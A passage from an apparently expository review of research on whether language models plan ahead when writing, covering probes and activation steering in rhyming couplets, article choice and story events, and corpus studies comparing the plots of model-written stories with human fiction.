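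At the end of each event, the researchers used the writing model's activations to predict the labels of later events. They trained the same kind of probe on embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarize a text, here the story up to that point. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 if every event with a given label ranks above every event without it. A predictor with no information scores the label's overall frequency. These are the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels:

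| Model | No information | Better of two text-only predictors | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The text alone accounted for 57 to 81 percent of the activations' advantage over no information. The remainder of that advantage is good evidence that the models had information about the next event in a readily usable form.

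In all four models, the activations predicted the types of at least the next four events, about a third of an average story, better than frequency alone did. But from the second event onward, they never significantly outperformed both text-only predictors, so beating frequency is not enough to show that the models anticipate the plot. For example, a story that has just introduced two feuding brothers will probably contain more changes between characters, and an embedding of the text can reflect this as well as the activations do.

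Jung and colleagues also tested whether the direction their probe found could affect the writing. They added it to OLMo's activations at every token of 100 new stories, at several strengths. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of events that changed something between characters by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Gemma's activations had given the best predictions, but in a smaller trial with that model, the same procedure never managed to both raise and lower the share, and high strengths made the stories incoherent. Because the direction was applied at every token, the OLMo result shows that it affects which kinds of events the model writes, but not that the model normally uses it to prepare for a particular event.

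The labels don't show how a story ends, since a quarrel and a wedding both change something between characters. A probe for endings would need a more specific target and different scoring. In the example of the omens, a probe could recover the model's probability of reconciliation, 0.692, exactly and still predict the ending of a single story correctly only 69 percent of the time. Researchers would do better to have the model continue each half-finished story many times and train the probe to predict how often each ending occurs. Dong and colleagues suggest training on such distributions for responses in general.

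The stories would also have to come in pairs that match in genre, subject and mood but have different likely endings. Both stories in a pair might have a stopped clock and a grieving family, but the father would usually come home in continuations of one and seldom in continuations of the other. Text-only predictors would have to attempt the same task, as would probes on the activations of a second model that had only read the stories. If the second model's activations predicted the endings as well as the writing model's, the probe would probably be detecting what any capable reader could infer. If the writing model's activations predicted them better, that would show that they contain something more specific about how that model tends to finish its own stories.

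## Do models write towards an ending they already represent?

A probe can't show whether a model shapes its text towards an ending, so the evidence has to come from interventions. Researchers have mostly used these to study much smaller targets than the end of a story, such as the last word of a line of verse or the noun that follows "a" or "an". In these cases, some models represent a later word and select the words before it to fit.

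### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning as having an internal representation of a word or concept that has two effects on what the model writes. It causes the model to produce that word or concept somewhere after the next token (forward planning), and it causes the model to write a context into which the word or concept fits (backward planning).

Forward planning can occur without influencing the words that lead up to the planned one. When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

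### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence that a model meets both conditions comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write most of the second line freely and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

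To see how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers trained a separate network to imitate its feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular word. They then traced which features contributed to the output. Because the trace describes an imperfect imitation, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the original model.

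The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, but this affected the last word only at the line break.

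When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the end of the line from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The evidence for backward planning is that the words before the last one changed to suit it. Hunger can be called a habit but has to be compared to a rabbit, so the two endings need different grammar several words earlier. The researchers also traced the word "like" separately and found that the "rabbit" features at the line break had promoted features for comparisons.

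They then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The added words overrode the rhyme with "light", and the model still wrote lines that led up to them.

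The 70 percent figure measures how often the word appeared, though, not how well the line prepared for it. One successful line is "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective could have replaced "green". Another ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature can represent the idea of the animal as well as the word.

It is also unclear how often the model plans without such help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their network may have lacked a feature for the word, or the model may not have planned. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

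### The same couplet in a larger model

In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned rabbits and habits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one vector from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's activations at the line break.

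In one case, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest they may have changed the wrong layer, the plan may be spread over several tokens, or their method may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

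This is good evidence of forward planning in a large model. It is weaker evidence of backward planning than the original, because "His hunger was like a" stayed the same and only "starving" changed before the last word. The experiment also uses only one couplet, and Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training, since Lindsey and colleagues published it in March 2025.

### Choosing "an" for an accountant

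The shortest possible plan extends one word beyond the next. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so its choice of article depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 such descriptions to the open Qwen3 models. Just under a quarter of the answers needed "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose through the middle sizes, but only the model with 14 billion parameters passed 80 percent.

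In a similar task, the model read that there were 5 dogs and then 4 left, and had to continue the text after "Now there". Small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog", because they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. On this task, the 8-billion-parameter model was already perfect. In a Spanish version, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model got more than 60 percent of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few features representing the coming noun.

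In the English tasks, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which usually got "an" wrong. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", since a model that writes "a" by default needs information about the noun only when the correct article is "an".

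A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passed through intermediate features that promote the article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

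In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed activations at the end of a question, for instance to shift the answer from "an eye" towards "a heart". In all 23 models, this also shifted the article before the noun.

In a further test, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt that said there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and ended with "Now there". When they shifted the model's activations towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93 percent of cases and "1" in 58 percent. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the shift must have carried information about the number, not just the verb. However, this was one of the most responsive prompts, and on most of the others the answer seldom changed.

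### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen3 on couplets, using 985 first lines on topics from childhood memories to climate. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In many successful cases, the larger models seemed to work roughly as the researchers had expected Claude to, starting the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the models rhymed too soon and sometimes too often, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

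To test for a plan, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. In the larger models, the second line used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the models often failed to rhyme even without this change, and it meets the condition for forward planning.

The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain, but they didn't lead into the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The researchers removed the last word from the model's original line and from the line it wrote under the change, then had the altered model fill each gap. It was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. So a change in the earlier words isn't enough to show backward planning if it only sends the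 line in a different direction.

The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes prepare a short phrase. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued sentences from simple children's stories. One model would have written that Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it", but instead wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a feature for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10 percent of the outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase before it.

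Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about couplets. They wrote lines for ten groups of rhyming words and averaged a model's activations for each group at a chosen token. To shift a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they added

s = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

at that token and left the rest of the run alone. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B's preferred second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the change, its preferred ending was "enduring sun and rain". When the researchers made the change at the last word of the first line, most of the 23 models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one.

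To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, so that nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. They then had the model complete what was left. If "And stood for years, enduring every" still led to an "-ick" word more often than chance, the line itself must have favored that ending. This happened in all the models. Lines written under the change favored the new rhyme to a similar degree.

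In four couplets by Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the change in the model's preference between the old and new continuations. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affected word choice only towards the end of the second line. The two versions of the brick couplet are the same up to "enduring", so the preparation there is also short. Such short preparation fits the phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found better than it fits a plan for a whole line.

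The models also seemed to represent a sound more strongly than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make one line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the probability by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

### Rhyme information at the line break

Claude's plan was at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a plan there in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they first trained probes on 1,200 passages of general text to predict the token a model would write a given number of steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency alone.

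In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. A probe at the line break predicted that word far better than the general-text probe did at the same distance, and much better than probes at the tokens the model wrote next. In Gemma 3, the probe at the line break outperformed the one at the first new token by at most 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models had a clear gap.

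A probe could succeed at the line break simply because the model attends from there to the word it has to rhyme with, without using the result. Ma and Rui therefore replaced activations with those from a run on a different first line, one that ended in "fear" where the original had "fright", for example. They counted how often the second line then rhymed with the replacement. These are some of the rates when they replaced the activations in every layer:

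| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the line break. In tests that replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63 percent at layer 33. The model evidently copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then read it from there.

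Next they looked for the components that do the copying. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and replaced the top five together. In the strictest test, they changed only the last word's activations, recorded what these five heads then passed to the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The new rhyme appeared 57 percent of the time, which was 90 percent of the effect of replacing everything at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

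The estimates are rough because each is based on five pairs of first lines with 20 samples per pair. The single-layer rate of 63 percent has a confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent. But the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to be due to sampling error. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would probably have concluded that several other models had a plan at the line break.

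### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. Maar and colleagues could shift rhymes effectively from the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so the two studies agree on the models they both tested. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for a plan. The features for "habit" had an effect only when that word was next, so the model seems to have improvised a good rhyme.

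The position of the intervention matters more. Changing activations at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in nearly every model, often in the earliest layers, where the vector still mostly represents the word the model has just read. Replacing "brick" with "pain" there is close to editing the prompt, and a model that then rhymes with "pain" needn't have planned ahead. It may have looked up the word only when generating the rhyme. An effect at the line break is harder to explain this way, because the line break has no sound of its own.

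*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B make early commitments that no later layer corrects, which Jacopin calls "prolepsis". One prompt ended just before the rhyming word, with "And found a hidden passage". Adding a feature for "around" at the last of 31 positions raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.46, and adding it anywhere else did nothing. The original version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Claude result. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position was the final token of the prompt, and the line break had no effect in these models. Since the rhyme was the very next word, this isn't forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

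Tests of backward planning in Qwen3 also differ, and Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion from Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled the gap, which may have hidden a modest contribution from the line. Maar and colleagues removed that pressure along with the first line, so their test can detect a slight preference. But it counts a model as planning even if the preparation is no more than writing "sun and" before "rain".

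Nainani and colleagues use the strictest definition of planning. They count a model as planning only if suppressing a feature for a future word removes that word from the output, changes at least one word in between, and changes the very next token. Gemma 2 2B sometimes met this standard on programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar problems, and even from one token to the next.

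This definition would fit fiction poorly, because a novelist's plan for the last chapter may not affect the next word. Nainani and colleagues also exclude any future word that already appears in the prompt, since the model might only be repeating it. In the clock story, that would rule out "clock", even though the ending depends on the clock having appeared earlier.

Larger models do plan more on most of these measures, but size alone doesn't determine how they plan. Gemma 2 9B used the line break, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B did not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn and a model has easier ways to reduce its loss. Teacher forcing may also weaken the incentive to plan, since it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have chosen the wrong article. Post-training seems to help. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned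 models generally scored higher than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that such training improved planning already present in the base model.

### From a line of verse to a chapter

The rhyme experiments show that a model that writes one token at a time can represent a word before writing it, and that this representation can affect the words it writes first. Maar and colleagues found signs of this even in base models, so next-token training can produce it without post-training. But a rhyme is much easier to plan than a plot, for several reasons.

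Unlike the poem, a story seldom determines what kind of word the model needs or where it has to go. The father could come home in the next scene, in the last one or never, and the story's form has no equivalent of the end of a line.

A rhyme is also a single word, and models have features for words whether they plan or not. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, the planning features appeared simply to represent the planned word and weren't specific to planning. No single word expresses "The father is dead and the mother has accepted it." The model could write that ending in thousands of ways, and some, like the ticking clock, mention neither death nor the father.

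A model may be able to keep a plan for an ending across a long story. Attention heads in Gemma can attend to the end of the first line from anywhere in the second, and the key-value cache would preserve a plan for an ending just as it preserves a rhyme. Keeping the plan achievable is harder. A poet whose line has gone off course can usually still reach the rhyme in the last few words, as the Qwen3 models did. But if chapter three establishes that the father's body washed ashore, no phrase in the last chapter can bring him home alive without contradicting it. A plan for a plot therefore has to affect many sentences long before the ending.

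The ability to plan rhymes also doesn't imply the ability to plan anything else. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry a rhyme contribute little to answering questions. Models seem to learn each kind of planning separately, where it is common and lowers the loss enough. Planning an ending would probably need its own training signal, which was very weak at each token in the omens example.

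The way Qwen3 completes couplets suggests how a model could write a well-formed story without planning it. It would write scene after scene. When the text began to look like the end of a story, it would attend to unresolved details and use one of them, so readers would see a setup and a payoff.

### An experiment on a plot event

The closest experiments on stories do not fully test this. Hanna and Ameisen swapped activations at the end of a prompt, but this rarely changed which animal appeared in the next sentence. Jung and colleagues did change the mix of events in whole stories, but they intervened at every token, so the model never had to carry a plan from one scene to another.

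A better experiment could adapt the methods used in the work on rhyme. Researchers would start with the same kind of matched pairs used for a probe for endings, with openings that differ mainly in how likely the father is to come home. They would average the activations for each kind of opening at the end of the first scene, then add the difference between the averages to the activations for a new opening, at that point only. The model would then write the rest of the story. For comparison, they would repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same size, as Jung and colleagues did, and with one that only makes the mood more cheerful.

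The father might come home more often even if the model had no plan, because the change could have made it mention a letter from him in the very next sentence, and the happy ending could then follow from the text. To test for a plan, researchers could take the middle scenes that the model wrote without the change, make the change at the end of the first scene, and have the model write only the ending. If homecomings still became more common, the representation would have lasted through scenes it hadn't influenced, which would be forward planning over the length of a story.

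To test for backward planning, researchers would take the middle scenes written with the change, remove the change, and again have the model write only the ending. More homecomings would mean that the scenes themselves had come to favor that outcome. This is Maar and colleagues' test on a larger scale. Its weakness, which matters more in fiction than in verse, is that a well-hidden plan would barely change the odds, because a skilled writer prepares for an ending without giving it away. Human readers could help, as they could in testing Elkins's claims. The best evidence would be a story whose ending people couldn't guess from the middle scenes, but in which readers of the whole story could find more preparation for the ending than in stories written without the change.

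Ma and Rui also warn that a representation inserted by researchers may affect a model in a way that its own representations normally don't, so researchers would also need to run the experiment in reverse. In stories where the model would ordinarily bring the father home, they would remove the direction at the end of the first scene. If the homecoming disappeared along with the small details that had made it possible, the model would have been writing towards that ending by itself. If the father still came home, the model might have kept a second copy of the plan elsewhere. Gemma 3 27B has something like this for rhyme. It still planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to either the last word or the line break, and failed only when they blocked both.

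## Do long stories written by models have an overall shape?

Researchers have found plans for rhymes in models' activations, but not yet plans for plots. Models' finished stories are easier to study, and researchers have compared tens of thousands of them with human fiction. These comparisons can show whether the stories have an overall shape, but they are weaker evidence of where it comes from, because a learned template, the prompt or a written outline can give a story a shape without any plan in the model's activations.

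### Ways of measuring an arc

The easiest measure to compute is a sentiment curve like those that Elkins and Chun drew for novels, often based on how positive each word is. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (2025) describes the best-known use of this method, in which Reagan and colleagues drew curves for 1,327 works of English fiction. Three statistical techniques produced the same six basic shapes: a rise, a fall, a fall then a rise, a rise then a fall, a rise then a fall then a rise, and a fall then a rise then a fall.

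Those six are also the only shapes that a curve with at most two turns can have, so a story can fit one of them without having been designed to. A sentiment curve also measures wording rather than events. The last sentence of the clock story contains no emotional word, so the curve would stay flat there, even though that sentence changes the meaning of Marta's whole winter.

Readers can instead mark turning points, such as the major setback and the climax. This measures events, but it assumes that every story has these turning points, and readers often disagree about exactly which sentence marks one. Language models can answer fixed questions about thousands of stories, such as how steeply events escalate. However, someone has to think of the questions first, and the answers include only what another model detects.

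Expert readers can judge qualities that nobody defined beforehand, such as whether an ending feels earned. But they are slow and expensive, and they may see coherence that the text lacks, as Bajohr noticed with his alphabetized sentences. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) used both models and people. Two small language models, used as editors, marked problems in stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers then checked a sample of the marks without knowing which system had written each story, and they generally agreed with the marks.

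### GPT-4's film plots

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, used three of these measures. They collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent, lesser-known films, disguised the titles and opening situations, and had GPT-4 write a synopsis from each title, opening and genre. Trained annotators then assigned one of seven arcs to each of 440 human and GPT-4 synopses and marked the positions of five turning points. These synopses averaged about 700 words.

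GPT-4 placed the first three turning points about where human writers did, but its major setback and climax came earlier. The protagonist's emotions were also less intense than in the human synopses, and this gap widened from the midpoint onwards. More than half of GPT-4's plots had a fall followed by a rise, which was the most common arc among the human plots too. GPT-4 almost never wrote some of the arcs that end badly:

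| Arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote an outline before each story. In one version, its instructions also defined three turning points and told it to mark them in the outline. Readers ranked this version the most suspenseful of three 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for the version with an ordinary outline and 46.1 percent for a version that used setbacks and climaxes written by people. Tian and colleagues report an improvement of "over 40%", which is the difference in percentage points between the first two figures, not a 40 percent increase in suspense.

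GPT-4 could therefore write a more suspenseful plot than it did by default, but it was less able to follow a particular arc on request. It produced the requested arc 54 percent of the time on average, 71 percent for a fall and recovery but only 33 percent for a steady fall. Some of these misses may reflect disagreement about labels, since the annotators agreed only fairly well on arcs (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). Synopses also have no scenes, so an early climax means only that the synopsis has few sentences about the ending.

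### Tidier plots than human ones

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared much longer texts by newer models. They took 10,272 short stories by human authors from published books and had a language model infer a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote 51,336 stories from these prompts. Stories averaged 4,753 words across both groups, human and generated.

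To find out how the stories differed, the researchers had GPT-5.1 convert 600 of them into structured summaries of their characters, events, chronology and other elements. GPT-5.1 then compared the summaries for each prompt and proposed questions with fixed answer choices, such as how often a story jumps in time. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 304 questions, and had Gemini 3 Flash answer them for every story. In a sample of 240 answers, Gemini's agreed closely with those of human readers.

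A classifier that used only the answers unrelated to style could tell human stories from generated ones with an F1 score of 0.93. These are some of the differences it could draw on:

| Property of the story | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
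| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

The models' stories also had tighter causal chains and fewer loose ends than the human stories. They have an overall shape, so Bajohr's description of machine narratives as chains of "and then" doesn't fit what these models write at this length.

The human stories had more flashbacks, more delayed revelations and more surprises that make readers reinterpret earlier scenes. Of these, the surprises come closest to the ticking in the clock story, and to the combination of surprise and inevitability that Elkins thinks is hard for models. So the models' stories had more structure that readers can follow in order, and less that they see only in retrospect.

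Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote stories with flat escalation. Events intensified less in its stories than in those from any other source, human or machine, and the endings tended to be quiet. GPT-5.4 subverted expectations in 41 percent of its stories, more than any other model, and Gemini favored tidy endings with a long wind-down. All five models learned by next-token training, so that training alone can't explain why Claude's stories escalated so little. Differences in data or post-training are more likely causes.

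The study's design may exaggerate the contrast in chronology. The models wrote from prompts inferred from finished stories, while the human authors had no such prompts. Each prompt is a kind of summary, and may put the events in order even if the author didn't. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which audits the method, examines how far each prompt bears on each property. It also warns that the labels for perspective don't fully measure what literary theorists mean by narrative voice. GPT-5.1 generated the questions to find differences, so they don't give a balanced picture of how similar the stories are overall.

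### One plot in many stories

When researchers read many stories by the same model, they often find the same plot. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", with a word such as "Norwegian" or "Angolan" in the gap. In the typical American story, a woman tired of the big city returns to her small hometown and learns that the community is losing touch with its past. She organizes an event that revives the town and decides to stay. In one story for Ghana, the protagonist revives a village by holding a festival and teaching everyone the traditional dances. In Norwegian stories, the protagonist may first meet spirits in the forest.

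No one read all 11,800 stories. Rettberg closely read those for four nationalities and sampled many others, and found that the same content kept recurring after about ten stories per country. The researchers chose a minimal prompt to see the model's default story, and they acknowledge that such prompts don't produce its best work. The study therefore shows what this small model writes when a prompt specifies almost nothing.

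In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) found repetition even when the prompt contained the beginning of a particular story. They gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote nothing similar in 100 continuations. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them, and a bakery served as a landmark in 16.

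To measure repetition in general, the researchers divided 100 stories and plot summaries into short segments. They then had a model continue each story 20 times from every earlier point. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from the end of segment j that contain an event like the one in segment i, the uniqueness of segment i is

Sᵢ = −Σⱼ 0.9ʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ

where j runs from 1 to i − 1. The weights 0.9ʲ give more importance to continuations from early in the story, so an event scores lowest if the model would often have produced it from the opening alone.

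Human stories scored much higher than stories by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3's scores rose only slightly when GPT-4 wrote the continuations, which means the two models tended to come up with the same events. But scores for single segments are noisy. One match in 20 continuations gives a score of 3.0, while no matches give 13.8, apparently because the program replaces a probability of zero with one in a million. An event that the model includes 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 20 continuations 36 percent of the time. The averages are more reliable because they cover thousands of segments.

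In the models' own stories, matches became more frequent as the continuations started closer to the event. This would be expected if models commit to no single story, since each new passage makes some later events more likely. It would also be expected if a model tended toward one plot and the text gradually revealed which one.

### A template or a plan

If most of gpt-4o-mini's stories end with a revived small town, the model has in some sense learned how a complete story of this kind goes, which could be taken as evidence that it represents whole stories. But the ending is much the same for Ghana and the United States, so it doesn't depend on anything in a particular story. The endings of Grimes's folktales likewise came from a template.

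A model could even repeat the same ending without a template for the whole story. Suppose every story starts with a return home, which leads to a meeting with an old neighbor 90 percent of the time. The meeting leads to news of a threat, the threat to a festival, and the festival to a decision to stay, each with the same probability. A program that chose each scene by looking only at the one before would complete this sequence in 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of its stories, so most of them would have the same arc even though the program represented nothing beyond the next scene.

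Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the opening, in which the woman comes home, and then inserting several unrelated scenes, such as scenes about a lawsuit over a car accident. A program that uses only the last scene would continue with the lawsuit. A model with a template could still return to the town and its traditions. Neither result would show that the model had a plan for this particular story. Showing that would require an ending that changes with some early detail the template leaves open, just as the meaning of the ticking depends on whether Marta's father stopped the clock.

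A familiar ending doesn't rule out a plan either. A romance novelist knows from the first page that the couple will end up together, but still has to work out how these two characters get there. The studies of homogeneity count how often a plot recurs, but they don't measure how well each story prepares for its ending. A generic ending that the story has carefully prepared for would be better evidence of planning than an original ending the story hasn't prepared for.

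Xu, Jojic and colleagues found that a predictable event came immediately after a distinctive one more often in models' stories than in human ones. They connect this with hurried pacing and abrupt endings that leave important mysteries unresolved, whereas human writers tended to build up a surprise and then resolve it. This seems to contradict *StoryScope*, where the models' stories had fewer loose ends than human ones. The difference may arise because Xu, Jojic and colleagues' earlier study used older models, or because its stories were only about 500 words long.

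### How much post-training explains

Bland stories could result from next-token training, from post-training or from the way people prompt models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, isolated the effect of post-training by comparing four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model released at successive stages of training. They cut off human-written stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, at 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent of their length and had each version write the rest.

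The researchers converted every sentence into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. The result is low if the text always moves on by about the same amount, and high if it lingers on a subject and then jumps to another. A separate program labelled the main emotion in each sentence. For *The New Yorker* stories, the approximate averages were:

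| Measure | Human ending | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Before post-training, the model wrote more conflict than the human authors did, so its later blandness can't come from a failure to learn about conflict. Post-training reduced conflict to well below the human level. It also made five continuations of the same opening more alike in style. Three other model families showed the same general decline in emotional intensity and unevenness between their base and instruction-tuned versions.

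Post-training didn't cause all of the difference, though, because more than a third of the lost unevenness was already missing in the base model. These measures also don't capture a story's arc. The percentages of emotions would stay the same if someone reordered the sentences, and a story full of conflict can still have a plot that doesn't develop. The study is good evidence about the texture of the prose, but it doesn't show that the base model wrote better-structured plots.

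Further training can reverse some of the sameness. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains a model on creative writing, then rewards it for varying genre, tone, style and names while maintaining quality. The stories became significantly more diverse in these four respects, which do not include plot. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had experts compare imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, some by models and some by writers with graduate training. The experts preferred the human imitations in 82.7 percent of comparisons when the models were only prompted, but preferred the models' imitations in 62 percent after the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works. Much of the models' apparent weakness, at least in imitating an author's style and voice, therefore came from prompting them rather than fine-tuning them.

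Prompting can also change the kind of story. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a model wrote first chapters of about 10,000 words that plausibly resembled human fiction in selected genres. But a first chapter can be convincing without resolving anything. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (2026), Elkins cites one recent study in which expert prompts changed which conventions appeared in the stories but didn't reliably make readers find the plots more varied. If that result holds more widely, plot is harder to vary through prompting than setting or style.

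Blandness and structural failure therefore need separate tests. A quiet story in which every scene prepares for the ending is bland but well constructed, while a violent story whose murderer was never mentioned before the reveal is badly constructed but not bland. GPT-4's cheerful endings and OLMo's neutral sentences are mostly evidence of blandness. Unresolved mysteries and stories that don't follow the arc they were asked to follow are evidence of structural failure.

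### Contradictions

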